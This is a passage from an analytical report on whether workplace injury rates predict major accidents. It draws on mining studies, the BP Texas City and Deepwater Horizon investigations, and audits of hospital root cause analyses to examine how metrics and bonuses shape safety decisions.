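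The number of deaths was also probably small. The papers report neither that number nor the size of the association. If the total was really 3.26 billion hours and workers died at about the usual rate for US construction, around 10 a year per 100,000 full-time workers, there would have been about 160 deaths, or 16 per firm. If one firm cut both its minor injuries and its risk of deaths by 40% halfway through the period, it would expect about ten deaths in the first half and six in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a single firm can't use its TRIR to tell whether its risk of deaths has fallen. That makes the rate a poor guide for most boards, but it doesn't settle whether minor injuries and deaths have the same causes.

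### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that fewer minor injuries mean fewer deaths goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied some 50,000 incidents in the 1930s. He reported that for each major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury, and he drew these ratios as a triangle. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) points out that his data are unavailable and that it's unclear whether they described one workplace or a whole industry.

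People have read two claims into the triangle: that the ratio of minor to severe accidents is roughly fixed, and that both kinds have the same causes. The ratio could be fixed even if the causes differed, and only shared causes would justify using data on minor injuries to manage the risk of deaths.

Suppose a construction firm has two hazards. In an average decade, trips cause 290 minor injuries and 0.1 deaths, while crane accidents cause 10 minor injuries and 0.9 deaths. Together they cause 300 minor injuries and one death, which could be drawn as a safety triangle. Halving trips would cut minor injuries by 48% and expected deaths by 5%, while halving crane accidents would cut minor injuries by less than 2% and expected deaths by 45%. A manager whose bonus depends on the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) therefore has more reason to work on trips.

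Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, cite one study that found distinct causes for accidents of different severity and another that found consistent ones. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) describes a later analysis that may reconcile them. Linda Bellamy examined 23,000 serious incidents and concluded that frequent minor incidents are informative about severe ones, but only within the same type of hazard. Near misses with cranes would then be a good reason to worry about cranes, but a low rate of cuts and sprains would be little evidence that the cranes are safe.

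National trends are also evidence against a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths, though weaker evidence than people sometimes suggest. The US recordable rate fell from 8.5 in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while deaths reached an eight-year high of 5,190 in 2016, according to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*. But this compares a rate with a count. Eight years earlier, the country was in recession and fewer people were working, so the rise in deaths doesn't necessarily mean work became more dangerous. The figures do suggest that deaths did not fall nearly as fast as recorded injuries.

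### Evidence from mines

The best data on whether lesser injuries predict deaths come from US mines, because mines must report their injuries, their hours and certain dangerous incidents, such as roof falls and fires, even when nobody is hurt. Yorio and Moore, who worked at NIOSH, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's record in one year predicted a fatal accident there in the next. Fatal accidents occurred in 668 mine-years.

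In the year before a fatal accident, mines averaged 3.62 injuries with lost or restricted days per 200,000 hours, against 1.70 in other years. For less serious injuries the figures were 1.44 and 0.87, and for dangerous incidents without injury they were 1.21 and 0.18. On the face of it, injury rates help predict fatal accidents, and near misses, which TRIR leaves out, predict them even better.

Yorio and Moore then estimated how much each extra event multiplied the odds of a fatal accident the following year. They first analyzed each type of event alone, then adjusted for hours worked and the other types of event.

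| Extra event in the previous year | Odds multiplied by, alone | Odds multiplied by, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Dangerous incident, no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent effect came from size, since a mine where people work more hours has more accidents of every kind. After the adjustment for hours worked, the two types of injury that make up nearly all of a recordable rate no longer predicted deaths, but severity still did. Mines that lost more than 100 days to injury in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a fatal accident the next year, compared with mines of similar hours that lost none.

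Yorio and colleagues repeated the analysis with 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 and got a partly different answer. With hours held constant, each extra lost-time injury raised the odds of a fatal accident by 2%, each other reportable injury by 4% and each near miss by 3%. All three results were statistically significant, but the result for disabling injuries no longer was. One reason for the difference may be that the second study tested each type of injury separately, whereas the first adjusted each for the others, which can hide the effect of injuries that tend to occur together. But that doesn't explain why disabling injuries were no longer significant, and the two samples overlap by seven years. Yorio and colleagues say the discrepancy casts doubt on a systematic relationship.

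Even if the later estimates are right, they are of limited use to a single mine. Ten extra reportable injuries would raise the odds of a fatal accident by about half, but only 413 fatal events occurred across all those mines in 12 years, so a mine with one and a half times the average risk would still most likely have none. Neither study adjusted for the type of mine. Nearly half the mines were sand and gravel pits, and if coal mines have more injuries and more deaths than gravel pits, some of the association reflects that difference rather than how well the mines manage safety.

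In some other industries the relationship is reversed. Yorio and colleagues cite Saloniemi and Oksanen's 1998 study of construction as evidence that sites with fewer injuries had more deaths. They also cite a comparison in which most US states with high death rates had low rates of non-fatal injury, and research on commercial aviation in which more incident reports went with fewer deaths. They suggest that pressure for low numbers can lead people to conceal risks until something serious happens. A simpler possible explanation is that reporting varies more than safety does. Deaths are much harder to hide than sprains, so places with poor reporting, and perhaps poor safety generally, will have low recorded injury rates and high death rates. The negative correlation would then reflect differences in reporting, and reducing injuries would not itself make deaths more likely.

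### Under-reporting

So far this section has treated injury counts as accurate, but in practice a supervisor often has some say over whether an injury is recordable. A cut is recordable if a doctor stitches it, but not if it is closed with an adhesive strip, which is first aid. In the firm with 50 injuries a year, treating five borderline cases as first aid would lower the count by 10%, and nobody could distinguish that drop from a real improvement in safety.

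*Take with a large pinch of salt* (Cooper, 2023) collects estimates of how many incidents go unreported. Comparisons between a British household survey and official reports suggest that workers don't report 57–80% of incidents. Cooper adds that employers leave out about half of the recordable incidents they should report to regulators. Some of this comes from confusion about how to classify injuries. In a 2015 study for Britain's safety regulator, 25% of the injuries that employers had classified as less serious were major, and 10% of those classified as major were less serious.

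*Construction injury rates may exceed national estimates* found that total injury rates during the construction of Denver's airport were more than twice the published US rates for construction in every year of the work. The gap was smaller for injuries that caused workers to miss work. This is what one would expect if employers elsewhere were mainly underreporting milder cases, where they have the most discretion, though the Denver site may have been unusually dangerous.

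Linking pay to the injury rate should make these problems worse. According to Cooper, about one in five safety professionals answer for their organisation's performance on lagging indicators such as TRIR. He also cites research showing that executive bonuses in construction can create pressure not to report injuries. The mechanism is convincing, and it also led Wells Fargo staff to open unwanted accounts. The size of the effect is less clear, because the British and Denver figures show that under-reporting is common but not that bonuses cause it. A better test would compare injuries that are hard to conceal, such as amputations, with sprains and small cuts, before and after a company introduces a bonus. If only the sprains and cuts declined, the bonus would have changed reporting rather than risk.

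Reporting can also increase for reasons unrelated to danger. In the later mining study, reports of near misses were 67% more likely in the year after a fatal accident, while the number of injuries did not change significantly. The most likely explanation is that miners and managers became more willing to report near misses. A company that judged its mines by near-miss counts would have rated these mines as less safe because they reported more openly.

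Clients award contracts based on small contractors' TRIRs, which is a puzzle for the multitask theory. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, a noisier measure should carry a weaker reward, so a well-informed employer would tie almost no reward to a small contractor's TRIR. Clients may not realise how noisy the rate is, or they may accept the noise because they have no other figure for comparing bidders.

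### Cooper's partial defence

Cooper agrees with the critics that misclassification and under-reporting make incident rates unreliable, and that using them to set managers' pay or blame safety staff is misguided. But he doesn't think critics have shown that the rates are useless for predicting deaths. Some studies find no predictive value and the two from NIOSH find some, so he considers the question open.

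Cooper is right that the critics overstate their case. An association that Hallowell and colleagues could not detect in ten firms may still exist, because random noise in a measure is more likely to hide a real relationship than to create a false one. The mining studies could average out that noise over thousands of workplaces. But their evidence is weaker than Cooper's word "strong" suggests, because the effects were small, the two studies found different injuries to matter, and both used counts of separate injury types, not TRIR. An association may also be easier to find in mining than in other industries, if roof falls and vehicles cause both the minor injuries and the deaths.

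The two sides are partly answering different questions. A regulator choosing which of 25,000 mines to inspect can benefit somewhat from a weak signal, because it will be right slightly more often across many decisions. A director judging whether one refinery is safer than last year can't average over thousands of refineries, and the main danger there is an explosion, which has little in common with an injury such as a sprained ankle.

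### Why rare disasters are harder still

That director might prefer to count explosions directly, but most plants have never had one. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much a clean record proves. If the yearly chance of a disaster at each plant is p, the chance of none in n plant-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is

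p ≈ 3/n

If ten plants run for ten years without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below 3% per plant. Showing that it is below 0.5% takes 600 plant-years without a disaster, which is 20 years for a company with 30 plants. If the company had one disaster in that time, it would need about 950 plant-years in all, or about 32 years.

Showing that a structural fix worked is much harder. Suppose a redesign halves each plant's yearly risk of disaster from 0.5% to 0.25%. To have a 50% chance of seeing a statistically significant difference, the company would need roughly 4,600 plant-years of data from before the redesign and another 4,600 from after it, with about 23 disasters in the first period and 11 or 12 in the second. With 30 plants, each period would last about 150 years.

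Now suppose the same company hires staff to answer alerts faster. It gets 50 alerts a week, and the response takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. After four weeks it has 200 response times, and their average is accurate to within about three minutes. If the new staff cut the average to 25 minutes, four weeks of data before the change and four after are enough to detect the difference. Real response times are less regular, so the company might need a few months of data.

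This asymmetry could produce drift even if everyone is honest and competent. If a board asks both teams for evidence of results, the alert team will have a clear answer by the next quarter, but the redesign team will have none in the directors' lifetimes. If the board then funds the work that has shown results, it will favour response, no matter how much risk the redesign removed.

The board could also judge the redesign on engineering evidence. Engineers can calculate how much pressure a vessel will stand, test a relief valve, or show that a process no longer contains enough flammable gas to explode. Such evidence can be much stronger than a few years without an accident, but most directors would have to take an engineer's word for it.

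## Accident investigations: good injury records before major disasters

Engineers use the term process safety for the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. They distinguish it from personal safety, which covers slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker at a time.

A plant can be good at preventing injuries and bad at preventing major accidents because the two require different work. A supervisor can see whether someone is wearing a harness or has left a hose across a walkway, and can correct it on the spot. An explosion is more likely to start with corrosion inside a pipe, a faulty instrument or a relief system too small for its load. Finding these problems takes inspections and engineering studies, and fixing them often means shutting down a unit that makes money. A plant can also neglect these problems for years before an accident happens.

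BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is the best-documented example. In July 2004 its managers told a visiting BP executive that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Eight months later an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

### The explosion at Texas City

The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews for the report.

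On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out, contrary to the startup procedure. The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. it showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet, and a separate high-level alarm had failed to sound.

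The liquid then overflowed into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down its side to three relief valves. As the pipe filled, the pressure at the valves rose from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, and the valves opened for six minutes. The liquid flowed through them into a blowdown drum, a vessel that receives emergency releases. The drum overfilled, and liquid shot out of its open stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud of vapour. At 1:20 p.m. the cloud exploded, probably because an idling diesel pickup truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

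The operators made serious mistakes, but similar things usually happened on a smaller scale. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. The tower had no device to cut off the inflow automatically when the level got too high. Such a device, a safer drum or trailers placed farther away could each have prevented most or all of the deaths, even if the operators had made the same mistakes.

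### The blowdown drum

The safer alternative to an open stack was a flare system, which catches the liquid in a large vessel and burns the remaining vapour. A flare has to be lit and working, so some engineers class it as an active safeguard, but it doesn't need an operator to notice a problem. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

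The drum's design dated from the 1950s. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, had a safety standard that allowed no new drums of this type and required refineries to replace old ones when they made major modifications. The Chemical Safety Board identified several occasions when Amoco or BP could have replaced the drum.

| Year | Opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Amoco converts the tower to a new use, a major modification | Amoco keeps the drum |
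| 1991–92 | Amoco planners propose eliminating open stacks | Amoco gives the work no separate funding, since it expects no regulation to require it |
| 1992–94 | OSHA cites a similar system on another unit and lists a flare as one remedy | Amoco contests the citation and OSHA withdraws it in a settlement |
| 1993 | A $400 million project would rebuild the sewers and replace all the blowdown stacks with flares | Amoco declines to fund it |
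| 1997 | Amoco replaces the drum and stack | Amoco installs similar equipment without a flare |
| 2002 | Engineers designing a flare line for a nearby unit ask whether to make it big enough for this one too | BP chooses the smaller line, saving $150,000 |
| 2002–03 | A project called Clean Streams considers connecting the drum to a flare | BP rejects the option and later narrows the project |

None of these sums is the cost of connecting this one drum to a flare. The $400 million included new sewers for every process unit, and the $150,000 was the saving from a narrower pipe. The explosion cost more than $1.5 billion. If preventing such an accident had been the 1993 project's only benefit, the project would have had to reduce the chance of one by about 27 percentage points to pay for itself, not counting the value of the lives lost. Amoco could reasonably have doubted that the project would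 reduce the risk that much.

The decision in 2002 is harder to defend. BP was already building a flare nearby. A wider pipe would not by itself have connected the drum to it, but it would have made a later connection possible. The refinery manager's instruction was to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The drum already had a history of serious incidents. The Board found eight between 1994 and 2004, of which two led to fires and six produced vapour clouds at or near ground level that could have exploded if ignited.

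The Clean Streams project, which began with the long-term goal of eliminating open stacks, comes closest to the drift this report describes. The team decided against the flare because budget cuts had delayed an up-to-date study of the unit's relief valves. It planned instead to send benzene waste to closed systems, while the relief valves would still vent to the drum. As the estimated cost of the whole project rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers narrowed its aim to meeting the refinery's regulatory limit of two tonnes of benzene waste a year. They then cancelled the work on this unit because the refinery could meet the limit without it.

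In the other cases, the companies chose to save money and meet only the minimum regulatory requirements rather than make the structural fix. Nothing suggests that Amoco or BP spent the money on faster response instead. The drum case is therefore strong evidence that companies can neglect a known structural fix for many years, but only weak evidence that response metrics were the reason.

The cost of a flare also can't explain where BP put the trailers. They were near the unit mainly because that was convenient for contractors working across the road. In 2003 staff at several BP refineries exchanged emails about whether trailers were too exposed to explosions, and in September 2004 another refinery warned Texas City about flaws in its method for deciding where to put them. Managers dismissed the warning because a checklist called for a distance of 350 feet, but in practice anyone who wanted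 to put a trailer closer only had to do an analysis. Moving the trailers would presumably have been cheap, so it is a better example than the drum of a fix that BP had no good reason to put off.

### Budget cuts and maintenance

Amoco had been cutting spending at Texas City for years before its merger with BP. An internal BP study found that total maintenance spending there fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut cash costs by at least 25%. The head of one refinery considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. In late 2004, BP's refining leadership asked for another 25% cut for 2005, and Texas City's manager negotiated and got less than half of it restored.

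By then the refinery looked much like the plants that Repenning and Sterman describe as caught in a capability trap. Its maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003–04, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. In an industry benchmark, it spent more on maintenance than similar refineries but ranked 79th of 82 US refineries for the share of time its equipment was available. BP's managers responded to the benchmark by aiming to cut maintenance spending by 25%. Du Pont had increased planned maintenance when it faced the same combination of high spending and low equipment availability.

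In the month they reported their record-low injury rate, the refinery's managers also presented a strategy of relying where possible on "more people-dependent and operational controls" instead of new hardware. They acknowledged that this would leave a "shrinking margin for human error". They were deliberately moving down the hierarchy of controls to save capital.

### What BP measured and rewarded

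BP's performance contracts for managers included deaths, injuries, days away from work and vehicle accidents, but no measure of process safety. The refinery's bonus plan weighted cost at 50% and safety at 10%, and in 2003–04 its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. BP counted a death as one injury when calculating that rate. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, yet executives raised its bonus scores.

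If bonuses influenced decisions at Texas City, the cost target probably did more harm than the injury rate, since it counted five times as much toward them. But the injury rate affected at least one important decision. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told investigators that executives had considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. The rate is a very noisy measure even of injuries, and executives took its improvement as reassurance about the separate risk of a major accident.

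BP could have used other figures that the refinery tracked, such as the share of corrective actions from process safety reviews that it completed on time. In 2003 BP removed this measure from the bonus formula, and the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager linked the decline to this change. The multitask theory predicts such a decline, but budgets were also tight in this period and there was no comparison site. Accidental releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Unlike explosions, releases were common enough that a rise this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though better reporting might explain part of it.

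The refinery had process safety figures that were nearly as easy to read as the injury rate, but BP didn't act on them. The choice of which numbers to tie to pay and promotion seems to have mattered at least as much as whether structural work could be counted. This is evidence against the idea that organisations neglect such work simply because they can't count it.

Consultants who surveyed the refinery in late 2004 found that managers paid close attention to individual safety because it "counted" for or against them while they were in the job. The consequences of putting off maintenance might come later, "on someone else's watch". The Chemical Safety Board describes frequent changes of leadership at the site, which would have strengthened this incentive.

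### The Baker Panel

After the explosion, BP followed a Chemical Safety Board recommendation and set up an independent panel chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) examined all five of BP's US refineries and found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence".

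The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and failure to invest had impaired process safety at Texas City. The Baker Panel believed that BP hadn't always provided adequate resources, but said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld them from safety projects because of cost. This difference partly reflects their tasks. BP instructed the Panel in its charter not to assign blame or duplicate the search for the accident's causes, whereas the Board examined the history of particular decisions. The Board's case is convincing at least on the drum, because it found cost among the recorded reasons for several of the refusals.

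The Panel found tolerance of serious departures from safe practice, and apparent complacency about serious process risks, at all five refineries. Only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. Toledo, another of the five, later had a fatal fire, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects with the lessons of Texas City. Most of the refineries with these weaknesses had no comparable explosion in the years before the review, so the weaknesses could not have predicted very precisely where or when one would happen.

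### Deepwater Horizon

In 2010 oil and gas burst from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people. Holmstrom's explanation, described earlier, was about BP's incentives. Beyond the evidence from Texas City, this accident provides a record of what senior managers paid attention to when they were at the site.

Four managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board when the well blew out. In *Management walks arounds*, the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins writes that they had arrived by helicopter about seven hours earlier on a "management visibility tour". UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Out of sight out of mind* recounts that they had also come to present the crew with a safety award, and did so two hours before the explosions. The award was presumably for the crew's injury record.

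There were already several signs that the well was "flowing", meaning that oil and gas were pushing up past the barriers meant to hold them. Quality Digest reports that the visitors heard about a problem with a test of the well's seal and accepted an assurance that it was "no big deal". They didn't ask how the crew was solving the problem or monitoring the flow of fluids in the well. In *Management walk-arounds*, Hopkins treats the visit as one example of how visiting managers take safety to mean "slips, trips and falls" and overlook the major hazards.

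These visitors had all worked on rigs and, unlike a distant board, could have judged the test for themselves. They seem to have focused on what they thought a safety visit was for. They may also have been reluctant to interfere with a crew during a difficult job, which is usually a sensible instinct.

The accident also doesn't fit a simple contrast between response and structural work. Drillers circulate fluid through a well and compare the flow in with the flow out to detect a problem, since a mismatch may mean the well is about to blow out. Hopkins (2011), in *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout*, argues that neither BP nor Transocean was serious about making this monitoring work. At Texas City, the level gauge and alarms were in poor repair. In both cases, the companies neglected detection as well as structural protection against major hazards, while paying close attention to injuries.

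### Hindsight

Investigators know the outcome, so they can pick out the warnings that turned out to matter. Quality Digest claims that the visitors could have averted the blowout by asking the right questions. That may be true, but the visitors had to choose among many possible questions without knowing which problem was about to kill people.

In 2003 BP studied major accident risks at the Texas City refinery and listed the top 80. The list included neither the drum nor the unit it served, which suggests the danger was less obvious before the accident than it seems now. The omission was partly BP's own fault. BP had never entered three of the drum's eight earlier incidents in any database, so anyone assessing its risk would have had an incomplete record.

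Documents written before the explosion are strong evidence that serious concern about safety coexisted with a good injury record at the refinery, because hindsight could not have influenced them. In January 2005 the consultants reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" among the refinery's workers. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

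### Disasters without a comparison group

Investigations start with companies that had a disaster, so they can't show how often relying on a particular number does harm. The Baker Panel noted that BP was "not alone" in using injury rates to measure process safety. If 90% of refineries used injury rates this way and the practice had no effect on risk, about 90% of the refineries that exploded would still have used them.

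Chance also affects which failures people study closely. In *The barrier-based system for major accident prevention*, Hoffman and Wilkinson compare Deepwater Horizon with the Montara blowout off Australia a few months earlier. The two blowouts had very similar technical causes, and Hoffman and Wilkinson attribute the difference in consequences to chance. Montara was still serious enough for a formal inquiry, but a well with the same faults that never blew out would not have had one.

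One study does include plants without accidents. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched injury records with reports of chemical accidents at 1,086 US facilities between 1996 and 2000. It counted an accident as major if it caused a death, an evacuation or order to shelter, environmental damage, or at least $100,000 of property damage. The 53 facilities that had a major accident averaged 2.62 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, 24% lower than the average of 3.46 at the others.

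The link between low injury rates and major accidents mostly reflects the type of plant. Poultry processors, for example, have many injuries and relatively few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have the reverse. Elliott and colleagues gave each facility a hazard score based on how far its stock of each dangerous chemical exceeded a regulatory threshold, with one point for every doubling. Facilities with higher scores tended to have lower injury rates. After adjusting for the score, they found no statistically significant relationship between injury rates and either major accidents or chemical accidents that injured people.

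Facilities with more than 10 injuries a year per 100 workers seemed to have more chemical accidents that injured people, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. With only 53 facilities in the major-accident group, the study could also have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. Isadore Rosenthal, who co-wrote the study, sat on the Baker Panel, but the result only partly supports the Panel's view. It suggests that a low injury rate doesn't show that the risk of explosions is low, but not that a low rate makes them more likely.

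If plants that can explode generally have low injury rates, investigators should expect to find a good injury record before an explosion, whether or not the managers were preoccupied with injuries. The Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA's focus on inspecting workplaces with high injury rates had reduced its attention to catastrophic accidents. Based on Elliott and colleagues' figures, such a focus would tend to send inspectors to poultry plants and away from refineries.

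The study didn't examine how managers used the injury rate, so it doesn't show whether rewarding a low rate draws effort away from process safety. Testing that would require comparing plants that have similar hazards but differ in whether they tie pay to injuries. Explosions are too rare to serve as the outcome, but accidental releases might be common enough, since Texas City alone had hundreds a year.

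## Audits of hospital records: what hospitals change after patients are harmed

Serious harm to patients is common enough that hospitals investigate it routinely, and most investigations end with a written list of proposed changes. Researchers can collect hundreds of these lists and count how many of the changes are structural. These counts give a broader picture than inquiries into a few famous disasters, although hospital investigations, like those inquiries, tend to start only after something has gone wrong.

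Hospitals usually investigate serious events through root cause analysis, a formal review that ends in a list of corrective actions. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a US guide to the method, recommends a team of four to six people who weren't involved in the event. The team visits the scene, examines the equipment, interviews staff and the patient or family, and draws a timeline to compare what happened with what should have happened. It then lists the contributing factors and proposes actions, typically within 30–45 days. Human error doesn't count as a root cause, because someone else working in the same conditions could make the same mistake. The team can only recommend actions, so a senior manager, preferably the chief executive, approves or rejects each one, and one named person becomes responsible for carrying it out.

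### Strong and weak actions

In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, adapted NIOSH's hierarchy of controls to classify the changes hospitals make after patients are harmed. Its version ranks actions in three levels from strong to weak, with weaker actions depending more on people's memory.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement illustrates strong, intermediate and weak actions with the case of a patient who slid off a chair while nurses were washing him in a shower room. A strong action would be using a shower chair with straps that prevent sliding. An intermediate action would be identifying patients at risk of falling and having extra staff help with their showers. A weak action would be retraining nurses in the showering procedure. Other strong actions include using tubing that physically cannot connect to the wrong machine. Checklists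 and software alerts are intermediate, while warning labels and new policies are weak.

Some of the boundaries between ratings are odd. Having two nurses calculate a dose independently is rated intermediate, but having one nurse review the other's calculation is rated weak. Bar codes on medicines count as strong, though they work only if nurses scan them. "Tangible involvement by leadership" also counts as strong, but one of its examples, leaders taking part in safety evaluations and talking to staff, removes no hazard. So the number of strong actions in an audit probably overstates the number of structural fixes.

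### What hospitals choose

The Joint Commission has required US hospitals to analyse their most serious events since 1997. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) covers 302 of these analyses, dated 2001 to 2008, from a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State. Only 106 of them proposed any change. In the rest, the hospital had judged that its care met the standard and that no action was needed.

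Training was the most common proposal, at 20%, followed by changes to a process (19.6%) and reminders about an existing policy (15.2%). The paper's abstract gives a total of 731 proposals, but its main text gives 499. Only the lower figure fits the reported average of 4.7 proposals per analysis, so the percentages are safer to use than the counts.

After staff left a sponge inside a surgical patient, one team wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. The hospital kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, even though it analysed every case. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions. That may be right, but the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and nobody knows how many objects it would have left behind without the analyses. (One of the researchers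 also advised the Foundation on its guide, so the two sources aren't fully independent.)

Hong Kong's public hospitals show a more extreme pattern. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, examined all 214 reports of serious events from 43 hospitals and institutes in the two years to September 2018. They rated 18 of the 760 recommendations as strong, 116 as medium and 626 as weak. Training and education accounted for 466. Of the 18 strong recommendations, ten called for standardising equipment or a procedure, three for simplifying a process and one for involving leaders. The other four, about one in 190 of all recommendations, called for altering a building, introducing a device after usability testing or physically forcing the correct action.

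Two Australian audits used much the same ranking. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) covered all 227 analyses of the most serious events in Victoria from 2010 to 2015. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) sampled 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023 in Victoria, New South Wales and Queensland. A smaller American study, *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* (2024), recorded 148 actions that one teaching hospital chose after 67 events.

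| Audit | Investigations or events | Strong | Intermediate | Weak | Investigations or events with no strong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | 214 | 2% | 15% | 82% | at least 92% |
| Hibbert and colleagues | 227 | 8% | 44% | 48% | 72% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 300 | 6% | 51% | 43% | 80% |
| *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* | 67 | 10% | 24% | 57% | at least 78% |

The "at least" figures assume each strong action belonged to a different event. The American researchers could not rate the remaining 9% of actions without more information.

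Most investigations led to no strong action at all, as the last column shows. A low share of strong actions would be harmless if each investigation had produced one strong action and several weak ones to support it, since new equipment usually needs some training and a new policy.

The division between intermediate and weak is much less reliable. In Hong Kong and Australia, reviewing an existing policy counted as intermediate, but in Hong Kong, writing a new one counted as weak. Policy reviews made up 250 of the 1,314 ratings in the study by Bowditch and colleagues, who sometimes gave one recommendation several ratings. Counting those reviews as weak would raise the weak share from 43% to 62% and leave the strong share at 6%.

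Most of these audits look at a single point in time. The closest thing to a trend is in Australia, where the share of strong actions was 8% in the earlier audit and 6% in the later one. The later audit covered more states and counted differently, so the difference is not good evidence of a decline. Hospitals may have favoured weak actions for as long as they have done these analyses.

### Which actions hospitals finish

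*Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* is the most useful audit for studying drift because its researchers also checked which actions the hospital completed. The hospital considered the 67 events in its safety review meeting in 2020 and 2021, and the researchers followed the actions through 2023. They reported completion rates, from which the number of completed actions can be calculated.

| Strength | Actions chosen | Actions completed | Completion rate |
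|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 84 | 82 | 97.6% |
| Intermediate | 36 | 29 | 80.6% |
| Strong | 15 | 11 | 73.3% |

The hospital failed to finish two of its 84 weak actions and 11 of the 51 others, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The gap in completion rates between strong and intermediate actions means very little, however, because finishing one more strong action would have brought the rate for strong actions to 80%.

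Some of the unfinished actions may have been late rather than abandoned, and a completion rate doesn't distinguish between the two. The hospital had about two years or more to finish each action, which is plenty of time to hold a training session but may not be enough to rebuild a room or replace equipment throughout a hospital.

The completion rate is easy to read, but it favours weak actions over strong ones. At this hospital's rates, a safety manager who chose only weak actions would expect to report about 98% of them completed, and one who chose only strong actions about 73%. Yet the strong actions could easily be better for patients. Even if an unfinished action achieves nothing, a strong action prevents more harm on average as long as it is at least a third more effective than a weak one when completed (97.6 ÷ 73.3 is about 1.33). This leaves out cost, which may well favour the weak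 action.

Some hospitals do have to account for whether they carry out recommendations. In Hong Kong, officials from the central Hospital Authority meet hospital representatives every six months to follow up on progress. The National Patient Safety Foundation's guide tells hospital leaders to review the status of actions periodically. It asks for at least one measure per action, which can be just a record that someone carried the action out, though it advises hospitals to measure outcomes as well. A hospital can produce such a record for a training session within weeks, but it takes longer to show that infections have fallen by 20%, one of the guide's example outcome measures.

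The audits don't show that anyone chose weak actions to protect a completion rate. The American study covers one hospital, and staff there could have preferred training because it was cheap or because they thought it would work. Failure to complete strong actions also explains little of their shortage. They were 11% of the rated actions that the hospital chose and 9% of those it completed, so they would have been scarce even if the hospital had completed every action. Most of the shortage arises when teams decide what to propose. A completion rate could affect that decision if teams expect to be held accountable for it, but the audits don't test this.

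### Counting incident reports

Hospitals also count the incidents that staff report, and many use the count to monitor safety. Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that this misunderstands what reports are for. Hospitals borrowed the idea of incident reporting from airlines, which use a report as a reason to investigate and whose investigators worry about receiving too many. Health systems often aim for ever more reports, on the theory that people report more where the safety culture is good. England's national system had collected 1.7 million reports, roughly a fifth of which concerned falls.

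The number of reports is hard to interpret because a decline may mean that staff solved the problem, or that they got used to it and stopped reporting it. The rise in near-miss reports after a fatal accident in the mining study was similarly hard to interpret. The commentary *Incident reporting and patient safety* calls monthly incident counts "largely uninformative" except as a guide to how willing staff are to report.

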